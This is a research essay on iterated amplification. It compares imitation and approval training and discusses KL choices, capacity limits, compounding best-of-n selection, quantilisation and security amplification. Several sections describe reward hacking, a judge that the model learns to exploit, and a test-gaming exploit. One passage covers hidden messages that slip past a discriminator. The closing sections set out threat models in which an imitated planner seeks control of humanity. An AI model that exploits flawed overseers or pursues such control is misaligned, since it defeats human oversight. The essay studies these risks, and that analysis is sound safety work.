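KL divergence is not symmetrical, so developers can choose between two versions. Likelihood training reduces *forward KL*, written $\mathrm{KL}(O \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which averages over the overseer's answers and penalises the student for leaving any out. *Reverse KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, O)$, averages over the student's answers and penalises it for giving ones the overseer wouldn't. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the two lead to the same student only under assumptions that rarely hold for large language models, such as enough student capacity and perfect training.

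Suppose an overseer estimates the cost of a transit line. The estimate is close to \$2 billion in 60% of sessions and close to \$6 billion in the other 40%, when the overseer assumes tunnelling. Within each group, the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of \$0.2 billion. The student can only produce a single normal distribution.

Under forward KL, the best bell curve has the same mean and spread as the overseer's estimates overall, so it centres on \$3.6 billion with a standard deviation of about \$2 billion. About 70% of the student's estimates then fall in ranges where the overseer almost never answers. Under reverse KL, the student settles on \$2 billion and never mentions tunnelling. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that when a student has to pick one of several separate groups of answers, its reverse KL is minus the logarithm of the chosen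 group's share. Here that is 0.51 nats for the cheap estimate and 0.92 for the expensive one. The student therefore picks the most common group, and nothing directly penalises it for ignoring the rest.

A student trained with forward KL may produce outputs the overseer never would, which is what imitation was supposed to prevent. A student trained with reverse KL mostly avoids this but may drop answers the overseer gives only occasionally, and one of those could be a warning.

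Neither reverse nor forward KL favours slow stacking over failure. If the robot always fails, its reverse KL is 3.0 nats, because the person fails one time in 20. Any slow stacking makes the reverse KL infinite, because the person never stacks the blocks slowly. Forward KL is always infinite, because the robot never stacks them quickly. Giving the robot a fixed one-in-a-million chance of a quick success makes forward KL finite, but failing the rest of the time still minimises it.

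Reverse KL penalises C somewhat more heavily. The imitator that gives C 10% of the time has a reverse KL of 0.37 nats against a forward KL of 0.10, and for the 1.4% imitator the figures are 0.024 and 0.010. This helps, but a low average is still not a guarantee. Reverse KL also requires the overseer to put a probability on whatever the student writes. A teacher model can do that, as in on-policy distillation, which has failures of its own, but a person can't do it reliably. A student that writes answers and learns from the overseer's scores is already partway to approval-based training.

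Language models show both patterns. According to *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026), a forward-KL student with too little capacity may spread its probability too smoothly in order to cover everything. Reverse KL tends to make students overconfident and less varied. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that, in theory, this narrowing should reverse when the gap between student and teacher gets large enough, but its language-model experiments found no such reversal on average.

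### What weak students learn from strong teachers

The best-known evidence on weak imitators comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's outputs as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations did not improve the models' scores on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, and sometimes lowered them. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and the raters often missed the errors.

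This is close to the case Yudkowsky worried about, where people can't tell the copy from the original. The raters were only comparing answers and nobody was trying to deceive them, yet their judgements were still weak evidence of the copy's quality.

Imitation worked better when the examples covered a task densely or the student was already strong, so this limit need not be permanent. The students had seen perhaps a thousandth as much ChatGPT text as pretraining text. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs resembling one factual test, its accuracy on that test rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger model also helped far more than adding imitation data.

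*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a given student learns best from a teacher of a certain strength, and that a stronger teacher makes the student worse. Iterated amplification strengthens the overseer every round, so by this account a student of fixed size would eventually get worse at learning from it. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that students learning from a teacher's written reasoning have this problem on some tasks, but that the advantage of a much better teacher usually outweighs it. On a few logic tasks, distillation barely worked with any of the teachers.

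So capacity limits are real, but they need not stop imitation early, particularly if students grow along with overseers. However, the evidence is about average performance, so it doesn't show which rare answers a student invents or drops when it can't imitate its overseer exactly.

### Meeting the student halfway

If the student can't do the task the overseer's way, the overseer could perhaps switch to a method the student can imitate. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a second AI system that guesses which of them produced a piece of work. Arthur's training rewards it for passing as Hugh. Hugh tries to pass as Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

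With the blocks, Eva would quickly learn that only Hugh stacks fast. Hugh would then slow down to ten seconds, which Arthur can match. If Arthur's stack collapsed, Eva would know it wasn't Hugh's, because Hugh never fails in this game. In another of Christiano's examples, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star that the AI can't learn to collect. Eva learns that only the human collects stars, and the AI may waste effort chasing them. The person can fix this by not collecting stars.

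Christiano argues that the game is safe because only Hugh optimises for any result in the outside world, and only when he decides how to do the task. But Arthur learns to do only what both he and Hugh can do, which Christiano calls the intersection of their abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving. Amplification would then have to build back up from that lower level. Hugh also needs to understand what Eva is looking for, and Eva must be able to tell success from failure.

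Cohen thought the scheme might combine the worst of both approaches, or at least do no better than imitation. A more specific problem is that Eva may miss some differences between the imitator and the person. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a person who photographs drawings of cats, and an imitator whose photographs also contain hidden messages. If Eva can't detect the messages, Arthur isn't penalised for them. Scoring by log probability, as in likelihood training, avoids this problem but makes it hard to tell when a model is doing badly in absolute terms. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles, Eva can check a grid and catch an imitator that doesn't, but a log probability doesn't show the failure as clearly.

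Capacity limits were also part of why Christiano moved towards approval. Wei Dai later summarised an email discussion from around the time Christiano and Ought, a research organisation testing whether people could split up hard questions, were making that move. By Dai's account, Christiano saw a big problem for imitation once the overseer became more capable than the models in training, because getting as close to HCH as possible wouldn't then give good results without "a rather sophisticated notion of 'close'". William Saunders, who had written about approval as William_S, also saw a practical reason for using it, since it made experiments with people easier to run. He still leaned towards imitation where possible. He thought approval could be outer aligned but, by Dai's account, had not yet written up the full argument.

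Dai suggested that the overseer simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. It could raise the difficulty until the student stopped learning well, then back off and try another way of improving performance. He didn't get a reply. His suggestion is a less formal version of meeting halfway, with the same loss of ability, and it seems a more natural first step than abandoning imitation. Its success depends on whether hard answers usually have versions that a student can copy. The answer to the transit question might, if the overseer writes out its calculation in small steps, but it's less clear that a judgement based on years of experience does.

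### Copying someone who keeps learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks imitation has a capacity limit that more training can't remove in practice. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues that a model can copy what a person knows today but not how that person learns new things over years. This is a large part of why he dismissed iterated amplification in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*.

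Byrnes gives the example of a program learning an Atari game by trial and error. A second model watches a million steps of this and learns to predict each next move. Developers then freeze the second model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could carry on improving as the original would. A real one, he says, would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. The only practical way to find out where a learning process leads is to run it, and developers who do that are no longer using imitation.

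Byrnes applied this to safety in a debate with Cole Wyeth, whose alignment plan relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion that imitation is probably safe. If a pure imitator can't keep learning, it will be too weak to matter much. If developers add another way of learning, the system is no longer a pure imitator, and the argument for its safety no longer applies. In Byrnes's example, a Pac-Man player that starts by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it then trained to raise its score.

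Wyeth answered that the extra learning could itself be imitation. A better algorithm could copy people over longer periods, including how they learn, and he saw no reason in principle why this had to be impractical. Byrnes granted that imitation could in principle find the human learning algorithm if developers had a family of algorithms that included it. But he doubted that they would ever have such a family, since searches over learning algorithms normally adjust only a few settings.

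Several commenters disputed the claim that frozen weights limit a model so much. One pointed out that a language model can write notes to itself and read them back, so its reasoning isn't limited to the few steps it can take between one word and the next. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model that has never seen linear algebra is given a textbook on it. He argued that the model would have to work out how all the unfamiliar concepts fit together again for every word it wrote, and that its own notes would just be more text to make sense of in the same way. Nobody has run this experiment. The first commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that it could use. Another thought Byrnes had identified a limit of the *transformer*, the standard language-model design, rather than of imitation.

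There is little experimental evidence. One commenter reported training a small network of a different design to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning successfully up to step 100. That is a counterexample to the broadest reading of Byrnes's title, but a very simple one. Another commenter cited a paper in which an imitator seemed to learn faster than its teacher. Byrnes answered that the imitator had probably seen the teacher's later, better play, and the commenter admitted misreading the graph.

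A commenter on the approval post cited GPT-5.4 Pro's solution of an open mathematics problem as a reason to doubt that this family of methods must stall. But OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so their results are weak evidence of how far imitation alone can go.

Byrnes's main argument fits iterated amplification less well than it first appears, because it concerns a model with frozen weights and amplification changes the weights every round. Each new model learns from an overseer who has had time to think with the previous model's help, so new ideas can reach the weights through copying, without a score for the model to maximise. But the overseer may not have any new ideas to pass on. In 2018 Yudkowsky asked how helpers who think for at most a day, long enough to learn algebra, could invent an advanced optimisation technique that none of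 them would understand. Byrnes also expects language models to fail at turning their own discoveries into new weights, but he kept that claim out of his post. When a commenter questioned it, he wrote "Time will tell!" and declined to argue.

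## Copying an overseer who searches for high-scoring answers

An exact copy of an overseer is only as safe as the overseer. An overseer who wants a good answer can collect many candidates, rate each one and keep the highest-rated. If the ratings have a flaw, a long enough search will tend to find an answer that scores well because of it, and a model that copies the overseer will learn to give such answers. The Goodhart effect then happens when the overseer chooses an answer, before the model copies it.

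### Two updates with the same limit

William_S worked through this case in 2019 by comparing two ways of training. He called the current model M1 and the amplified overseer M2. Any question Y has a set of possible answers, such as all texts under 100 characters. M2 can rate a candidate X from this set by answering "How good is answer X to Y?"

In his version of imitation, the search starts with M1's answer to Y as the best so far. The overseer repeatedly draws a candidate answer, rates it, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. After a set number of draws, training makes M1 more likely to give the best answer found. The reinforcement learning version is the usual approval update, with M2 giving the ratings.

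If the overseers can sample as many answers as they like, they eventually find the highest-rated one and keep it. A perfect imitator then gives that answer every time. Reinforcement learning with unlimited training also ends up giving that answer, because training keeps making it more likely relative to the others. William_S concluded that, without limits on computation, imitation and reinforcement learning can do the same tasks in much the same way.

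In practice, a model may learn faster by imitation than by reinforcement learning if it starts from good human examples, because it doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error. Imitation may also produce fewer surprises, since the model uses only processes that people demonstrated. Reinforcement learning may be faster if the human examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly.

### Whether this is still imitation

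Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, both objected that this wasn't imitation as they understood it. Dai pointed out that an overseer might deliberately search only a little, for safety, and so miss the top-rated answer, and that a faithful imitator should reproduce that caution. Shah thought both methods were reinforcement learning, because replacing M2's rating with any other reward turns the supposed imitation method into an ordinary way of maximising reward by random search. For Shah, imitation would mean putting many questions to M2, recording the answers and training M1 on them.

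William_S replied that he meant a person who may do anything they like, including run the search. M2's recorded answers would then already be the ones that scored highest in searches, and Shah's procedure would train M1 on them. Developers could tell the person to search less, but William_S thought it might be hard to do that without losing ability, and somebody would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

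Shah's definition is more natural, but it doesn't remove the problem. The training data contain only the question and the final answer, so the cross-entropy loss on an answer is the same whether the overseer wrote it directly or picked it from 4,000 candidates. Any protection has to come from rules about how the overseer works, which the copying objective doesn't include.

### Three perfect rounds

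Suppose the overseer draws $n$ candidates from the current model and keeps the one with the highest rating. This is *best-of-n sampling*, and it is possible to calculate how far it moves the answers. Give each answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that it beats. Assume that answers never tie or repeat. A single draw is then equally likely to have any rank, while the best of $n$ draws has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence of the chosen answers from the original ones is

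$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 16 draws, this comes to about 1.8 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a model says yes or no with equal probability, choosing among its answers can't move it by more than 0.69 nats, however many are drawn.

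Now suppose that a new model copies this overseer perfectly. In the next round the overseer again draws 16 candidates, but each is already the best of 16 answers from the original model, so the winner is the best of 256. A third round makes it the best of 4,096, at a divergence of about 7.3 nats. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, give the general rule that $M$ rounds of best-of-$N$ are equivalent to one round of best-of-$N^M$. They use this rule to replace one very large search with many rounds that each take little compute, with $N$ as small as 2.

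In the three-answer example, the original overseer gives the flawed answer, C, 0.1% of the time and rates it highest. If the rating never changes, three rounds have the following effect.

| Perfect rounds of copying | Equivalent single search | How often the model gives C | KL from the original if answers never repeat | KL from the original in this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 draw | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
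| 1 | 16 draws | 1.6% | 1.8 nats | 0.4 nats |
| 2 | 256 draws | 23% | 4.5 nats | 1.3 nats |
| 3 | 4,096 draws | 98% | 7.3 nats | 6.7 nats |

Every round used only likelihood training, and every imitator had zero divergence from the overseer it copied. After the first round the model looks better than before, because B has vanished and C is still rare. The growth is like that in the earlier tree, where each person passes the best of three answers upward. Here it happens across rounds of training, so someone inspecting any one overseer would find only a modest search.

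Sessa and colleagues also show that the link with reinforcement learning holds for limited searches, not just William_S's unlimited one. Best-of-$N$ answers are exactly what a model would give if it maximised a reward based on rank, minus a penalty of $1/(N-1)$ per nat for moving away from the original model. With 16 draws the penalty is 1/15 per nat, and after three rounds it is 1/4,095. They conjecture that rewarding rank makes reward hacking less likely than usual, because it mainly encourages a model to avoid bad answers. This wouldn't help with C, because C has the top rank.

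Real people don't choose so consistently. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study a person who usually picks the best of several candidates. In their example, an image generator offers four pictures for each request, and only the one the user picks goes into a later training set. They prove that if each new model learns only from such picks, the average reward rises every round until only top-reward answers are left. With very many candidates, $t$ rounds give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of $1/t$ per nat.

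An inconsistent person therefore slows the process but doesn't stop it. If the rewards are the ratings, 0.8 for A and 0.95 for C, then C becomes only about 16% more likely relative to A in each round and would take 44 rounds to overtake it.

### Fine-tuning on the best outputs

Developers already train models in a similar way. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, lists repeated fine-tuning on a model's own output as one of two main ways to build training sets for these agents. Developers often filter that output first. For example, *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and learns by imitating runs that passed a check. New runs are added each round.

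Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain what this has in common with maximising a score. Let $p_0$ be the model that produced the data, and let $R(a)$ be 1 if answer $a$ passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that the new model's answer passes is the average of $R$ over its answers, which one can rewrite as an average over the old model's answers:

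$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta}[R(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_0}\left[\frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_0(a)}\,R(a)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_0}\left[R(a)\ln p_\theta(a)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The inequality holds because $x \geq 1 + \ln x$ for any positive $x$. The average on the far right is the log-likelihood of the answers that passed, times a fixed number. Imitating those answers therefore raises a lower bound on the score that reinforcement learning would maximise.

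The bound is exact when the new model equals the old one and gets looser as they move apart, so one round of imitation can change the model only by a limited amount. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly says that training on successes alone keeps a model close to its data until developers collect new samples. But each round collects new samples. *Agent Q* (2024), which used such methods as baselines for training web agents, observes that only the limited number of rounds keeps the model near its starting point.

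A fixed pass mark optimises much less strongly than picking the best of several answers. If the overseer accepts any answer rated above 0.7, then A and C pass, and a perfect imitator gives C 0.14% of the time. All of its answers now pass, so a second round changes nothing. The main danger is on questions the model can almost never answer honestly. Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 solves a programming problem, while one in 1,000 passes the tests by exploiting a gap in them. About 99% of the passing attempts are then exploits, so a perfect imitator of those attempts will cheat at the same rate after a single round.

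Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that such a process can exploit a scorer's weakness without anything in it understanding that weakness, because keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough. In one of Wahi's cases, an edit to a model's instructions raised the share of its explanations accepted by an AI judge from 23% to 80%. The edit had adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the model was no more accurate at identifying defects. However, Wahi points out that a scoring error does no harm unless it changes the ranking. For example, a judge who gives every answer two points too many will still pick the right one.

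*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which true quality sometimes rose and then fell as the number of draws, $n$, increased. In other cases it fell from the start, or stayed low at first and then suddenly improved. A developer who tests a few values of $n$ could easily draw the wrong conclusion about larger ones.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studies whether a trait grows when language models train on model output for several cycles, and mostly finds that it doesn't. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that misalignment can build up when the teacher is a copy of the model that also sees feedback, such as the word "Excellent", which the student never sees. The results may differ because feedback pushes the model slightly in every round, while plain copying adds no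 new pressure. This explanation would fit the arithmetic above, but neither paper tests an amplified overseer.

Developers can slow the build-up by mixing in original data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of where it started, though the reward still rises. The bound can be loose. In the three-answer example, if half of each round's training data came from the original overseer and half from best-of-16 choices, C would settle at about 50%. With nine-tenths original data, it would settle at about 7%, still 70 times its original rate. *CUA-Master* restarts every round of fine-tuning from the same base model to avoid "optimization drift". That may help when copying is imperfect, but a perfect imitator would match the data wherever it started.

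### Limiting the search

Christiano and Dai disagreed about what to do. Dai had asked how to stop reinforcement learning from finding a weakness in the overseer. Christiano thought developers could keep the model close to its original behaviour, or use his game of meeting halfway. But he wanted to make the overseer secure enough to survive a search, because he considered the weakness a problem in any case. Searching many actions for the best-rated one is a good algorithm, and he thought a system would need it to compete with rivals. Amplification also "does optimization anyway", in his words, because it amplifies the optimisation that each person in it does.

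Dai replied that it matters who does the searching. An overseer knows the question and can decide how many candidates to test, or avoid generating the kind most likely to trigger a flaw in the ratings. The search inside reinforcement learning is "dumb" by comparison. Its designer has to choose the safety limits in advance and apply the same ones to every situation.

The three-answer example partly supports Dai, since C usually wins a search of 1,000 draws but rarely one of ten. However, three rounds of ten draws are equivalent to one search of 1,000. The overseers in the third round may think they are being careful, because they can't see how much selection went into the candidates. To keep the total over three rounds equivalent to 16 draws, overseers could use only about 2.5 draws per round. Dai's case-by-case limits would therefore require somebody to keep count across the whole history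 of training, and later overseers would be able to search very little.

William_S leaned towards imitation but worried that there are many problems imitation can't solve without a search for high approval. One is finding better ways to split questions than the ones people already use, since nobody can demonstrate them.

### Quantilisation

Dai also suggested replacing maximisation with *quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. A quantiliser ranks the options in a trusted distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that the expected harm from picking from the top 10% is at most ten times the expected harm from following the trusted distribution, and at most 100 times for the top 1%.

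The guarantee holds however bad the rating is, because picking from the top tenth can make an answer at most ten times as likely. In the three-answer example, picking this way raises C from 0.1% to 1%, and nearly all the other answers are A. Training a model once to imitate the top-rated tenth of a trusted person's answers has the same effect. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee, since it can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely.

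The guarantee weakens with each repetition. Selecting the top tenth three times in a row leaves the top thousandth, which contains only C. MIRI says that ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games, where a limit on each move may not limit the whole sequence much.

Quantilisation limits ability because the limit on C applies to good answers too. If one person in 1,000 would have a brilliant idea about the transit question, a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth will produce it at most once in 100 attempts. Developers could stop the build-up by going back to the original people's distribution in every round. But the purpose of amplification is to reach answers that an unaided person would almost never write, and a quantiliser that makes them at most ten times as likely would still rarely produce them. Quantilisation therefore looks more useful for a single cautious step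 than for a long series of them.

### Making the overseer harder to fool

Christiano's main hope was *security amplification*, which means turning a system that behaves badly on some inputs into one for which such inputs are much harder to find. In *universality and security amplification*, he distinguishes this from making a system more reliable. If a person has a destructive urge on one random day in a million, a large group of copies can outvote the one that has it. But if a clever argument would convince the person to sabotage the project, it would convince all ten of ten copies shown it. C exploits a weakness of this second kind. Three raters who each independently miss its flaw a tenth of the time would all miss it once in 1,000 attempts, but three raters are no better than one if the flaw fools everyone.

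His proposed method was *meta-execution*, in which no single copy looks at the whole input. One copy would check whether a particular conclusion in C follows from two premises, another would check a cost figure, and others would decide how to combine the results. C would then have to pass many small checks, most of which leave little room for persuasion. A new model would learn from this more secure overseer, and the process would repeat. Christiano hoped it could also remove weaknesses nobody had identified, including those that let an input corrupt a human overseer.

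The overseer would have to improve quickly. If each round keeps the best of 16 candidates, C stays at 1.6% after the first round only if every new overseer catches about 15 out of 16 of the flawed answers that fooled the last one. William_S suggested two other ways to keep up. The overseer could spend more computation on each new candidate as the search goes on, or it could reject many answers that are probably good to be sure of rejecting the bad ones. He said both were still "in the IOU status".

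Security amplification also makes overseers less capable. Meta-execution works only on thinking that people can split into small pieces, and they may be unable to split a judgement that rests on unexplained intuition. Hubinger doubted that overseers who see so little of a problem could do much. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. He also warned that the approach would remove only the weaknesses that came from people and would leave any that training introduced.

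More recent work tries to repair the judge before anyone optimises against it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study an AI judge that agrees with experts on typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones. They take outputs from a model already optimised against the flawed judge, give extra weight to the less common ones, and have experts label those. A sample from the model before that optimisation would rarely include the outputs the judge overrates.

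They analyse a simple case in which the judge overrates every bad output and each expert label corrects only the output it applies to. Suppose 100 bad outputs together make up 0.1% of what the model produces. By their formulas, even after experts label 71,000 ordinary outputs, there is a 95% probability that optimising the model against the judge would make at least a tenth of its outputs bad. With their sampling method, about 1,500 labels would be enough to fix the judge with 95% probability. The method also reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy.

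This is a large saving, and it suggests that developers should look for an overseer's blind spots by optimising against them. But it depends on experts who can recognise a bad output. In the first round of amplification, a person might have access to such experts. By the tenth round, the overseer is supposed to be better than any available expert, so only the next overseer could check its ratings, and that overseer learns from them.

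## Whether copying a planner produces a dangerous planner

When an overseer rates thousands of written candidates, the search is visible and the candidates can be counted. People also search in their heads, as when someone choosing between two transit designs imagines what would follow from each. A model that predicts such choices well may have to do something similar. If so, training by imitation would produce a learned optimiser, a model that itself searches for actions serving some objective, though nobody chose that objective.

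### Krueger's argument

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, calls this one of the more troubling problems facing a number of proposals for safe AI. The argument goes as follows:

1. A person's decisions come partly from planning.
2. Suppose a flexible model that favours simple explanations learns to imitate those decisions. It should presumably arrive at a good approximation of the process behind them, planning included.
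3. It probably won't arrive at exactly the right process.
4. Imitation might therefore produce a model that plans for something people don't want. Such a model would probably have *instrumental goals*, meaning things worth getting because they help with almost any aim, such as money or control. That would make it dangerous.

Krueger's example of a wrong process is one that lacks the person's limits. A person may plan only so far ahead, or care only up to a point how well things turn out, and the model might learn the planning without the limits. An adviser who works on a transit plan until Friday's deadline is harmless, but a planner with the same aim and no deadline has reason to gather money, influence over the city council and anything else that makes a good transit system more certain.

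The post is tentative. It says the errors may be harmless, and that developers could rule out planning by restricting the kinds of model they train. That restriction could hurt performance, since a model that can't plan will be bad at predicting someone who does. The post adds that the argument applies to anything whose decisions look like the result of long-range planning, not just to individual people. An amplified overseer should fit that description better than one person does.

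Michael Cohen replied in an online exchange the same year. He first took the worry to be about human-like planning for slightly inhuman goals, which he didn't think would be catastrophic. Krueger explained that he meant superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than human planning with all its restrictions.

Cohen answered that the data would rule this out immediately. A predictor might consider, for every possible goal, the hypothesis that the person in the data is a superhuman planner pursuing it. For most goals, such a planner would have taken over the world or done something equally drastic, which the people in the data have not done. The remaining hypotheses describe planning of roughly human quality, perhaps for a slightly wrong goal. Cohen accepted that a good imitator would contain a planner, and thought something would have gone very wrong if it didn't. But people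 are weak, lazy and cautious planners, and he expected their copies to be the same.

Cohen's reply works only if the training data include situations where an unlimited planner would visibly act differently from the person. Suppose, for illustration, that the person's limits take 10 extra bits to describe, and that the learner halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit. The learner then starts out favouring the unlimited-planner hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. Suppose also that on each decision where the two hypotheses disagree, what the person did is 1,000 times as likely under the limited-planner hypothesis. After one such decision the odds are about even, and after two they are nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour of the limited planner. But a million decisions on which the hypotheses agree would not change the odds.

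Krueger called it a very good argument but said he was still working out how decisive it was. He doubted that a neural network would weigh hypotheses as neatly as Cohen's predictor. He pictured learning as a series of "aha" moments, with the network memorising whatever its current explanation doesn't cover. In one such moment the network might learn that the behaviour it is copying is planning, and it might learn the bounds and shortcuts of human planning only later. It would be dangerous in the period between.

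A period during training when the model lacks the limits is less alarming than it sounds, because a model in training only assigns probabilities to answers that somebody has already written, and nobody acts on its output. The danger would arise only if the model were used before it had learned the limits. In iterated amplification, though, each round's model is used to help the overseer as soon as the round ends, so developers would need to know that it had learned them by then. They couldn't infer this from a low average loss if only a few training questions depended on the limits.

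Cohen and Hutter rebut Krueger's argument more fully. In their version of it, "do X optimally" is often simpler than "do X as a person would". An imitator might therefore adopt the first wherever both fit the data, and then seize control of humanity to make sure X gets done. They reply that a learner's model has to fit all of its data, and that one which acts like a person in most situations but optimally in A, B and C would be oddly complicated. This reply wouldn't apply to a dataset of only optimal actions, but people can't generally recognise optimal actions, so it's unclear how anyone could build one.

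Cohen and Hutter also think the argument confuses two meanings of competence. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is competent in the ordinary sense. Taking over the world to make sure the paper is good would be competence in another sense, and nobody in the data has ever behaved like that. A learner clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to notice the difference. This reply works for an imitator because its training scores it on this knowledge, but not for a reinforcement learner, which may know what people want and still choose whatever earns the most reward. Cohen and Hutter also reject the idea that a learner might settle on the dangerous explanation because it is only a small edit away from the right one. If the edit improves the predictions, an advanced algorithm should make it.

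This argument is persuasive about behaviour in situations the data cover, but less so about what a neural network will contain. The chess evidence below suggests that real networks can be cumbersome in the way Cohen and Hutter find implausible. The protection also weakens as amplification makes overseers stronger, because the data are evidence only against planning much better than the overseer's.

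### A goal inside the predictor

Krueger's planner comes from the person in the data, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that planning would come from the work of thinking itself. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions, need goals to decide how to think, because they have to plan what to find out and pick an answer from a vast number of possible ones. He was responding to people who assume that such systems need no goals. When a person asked the time says "7:30", the answer depends on a watch they bought and a skill of looking at things that they learned as an infant, even though they don't feel as if they are pursuing anything.

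Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument about imitators. Predicting people very well requires deciding what to attend to and what to think about next. Some part of the model makes these decisions, with accurate prediction as its goal. Most goals are easier to reach with complete control over humanity, so according to this argument, that part of the model will try to gain it.

Their reply is that the attention-director is unlikely to learn that its choices can affect the outside world. Its only actions are choices about what to calculate. On a narrow picture of those actions, each choice affects the rest of the calculation, and nothing after the prediction comes out matters. On a wide picture, each choice also changes the state of a physical computer and, through it, the outside world. A running calculation normally affects nothing outside the computer until it finishes, so both pictures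 fit everything that has happened so far, and the narrow one is simpler. An attention-director that relies on the narrow picture has no reason to look for a way to affect the outside world, so it is unlikely to find evidence for the wide one.

Cohen and Hutter argue that understanding Earth well enough to predict people doesn't automatically give a model the wide picture, even though Earth contains the computer. They reason that a planner must compare all the actions it could take, while the real Earth contains only the one it does take. To consider the others, it needs an additional rule linking each possible choice to the memory of one particular machine, and understanding physics doesn't supply that rule. They add that gaining control makes most sense for long-term goals, whereas accurate prediction is a very short-term one.

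The reply looks strongest for a model whose training data contain nothing about how such models run. Language models train on a great deal of text about computers and AI, which describes much of the link between a calculation and a machine on Earth. This makes the wide picture easier to learn, but still not useful for predicting the next word. Cohen and Hutter therefore seem to have the stronger argument here, as long as the attention-director is used only for prediction.

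### Simulated and controlling planners

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued more directly that if an imitator can simulate a person doing maths, or working out how to reach a goal, then the ability to do those things exists somewhere inside it. This is hard to deny. Cohen and Hutter don't dispute it, but they reject the further claim that the planning routine will work out that controlling people is the best way to reach its goals, and will then control them.

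A planning routine needs a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what each action does. Given the goal of manufacturing computers, with keystrokes as the actions, it might return a sequence that would email suppliers and pay them from a bank account. Inside an imitator, that sequence is only information about what a person might type, and no computers get made unless something carries it out. Cohen and Hutter mention one exception. If the available actions consisted of writing values into the memory where the routine stores its output, finishing the plan would also carry it out. But people don't plan in those terms, so learning to imitate them does not push the model towards setting up the routine that way.

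This is the difference between a planner that a model simulates and a planner that controls what the model does. Let $\pi$ be a plan the overseer might form on reading question $q$. A model with a *simulated planner* works out which plans are likely and what the overseer would write given each one:

$$p_\theta(a \mid q) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid q)\, P(a \mid \pi, q)$$

A model with a *controlling planner* gives the answer whose consequences best serve a goal $U$:

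$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \mid \text{the model answers } a\,\right]$$

Suppose an overseer, asked about the transit designs, would think through a ten-year construction schedule and then, being tired, write two vague sentences in favour of design A. The simulated planner reproduces the schedule, and the model gives those sentences a high probability. A controlling planner with the goal of getting design A built would write whatever was most likely to achieve that, which might be a long, persuasive case. Likelihood training penalises that case because the overseer wouldn't have written it.

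The two can look the same from outside. If the overseer is trying hard to persuade the city council, a faithful simulation will also produce persuasive text that serves a goal in the world. But the goal is the overseer's, and the simulation optimises for it about as hard as the overseer would. This is reassuring if people trust the overseer, but it also means that a simulated planner isn't automatically safe.

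Cohen and Hutter show that the ability to plan doesn't by itself put a planner in control, but they don't show that training prevents a planner from being in control. Nothing in the design of a neural network separates a simulated plan from the parts that choose the output. The equations describe two things a network could compute, and we need experiments to find out which one it does compute.

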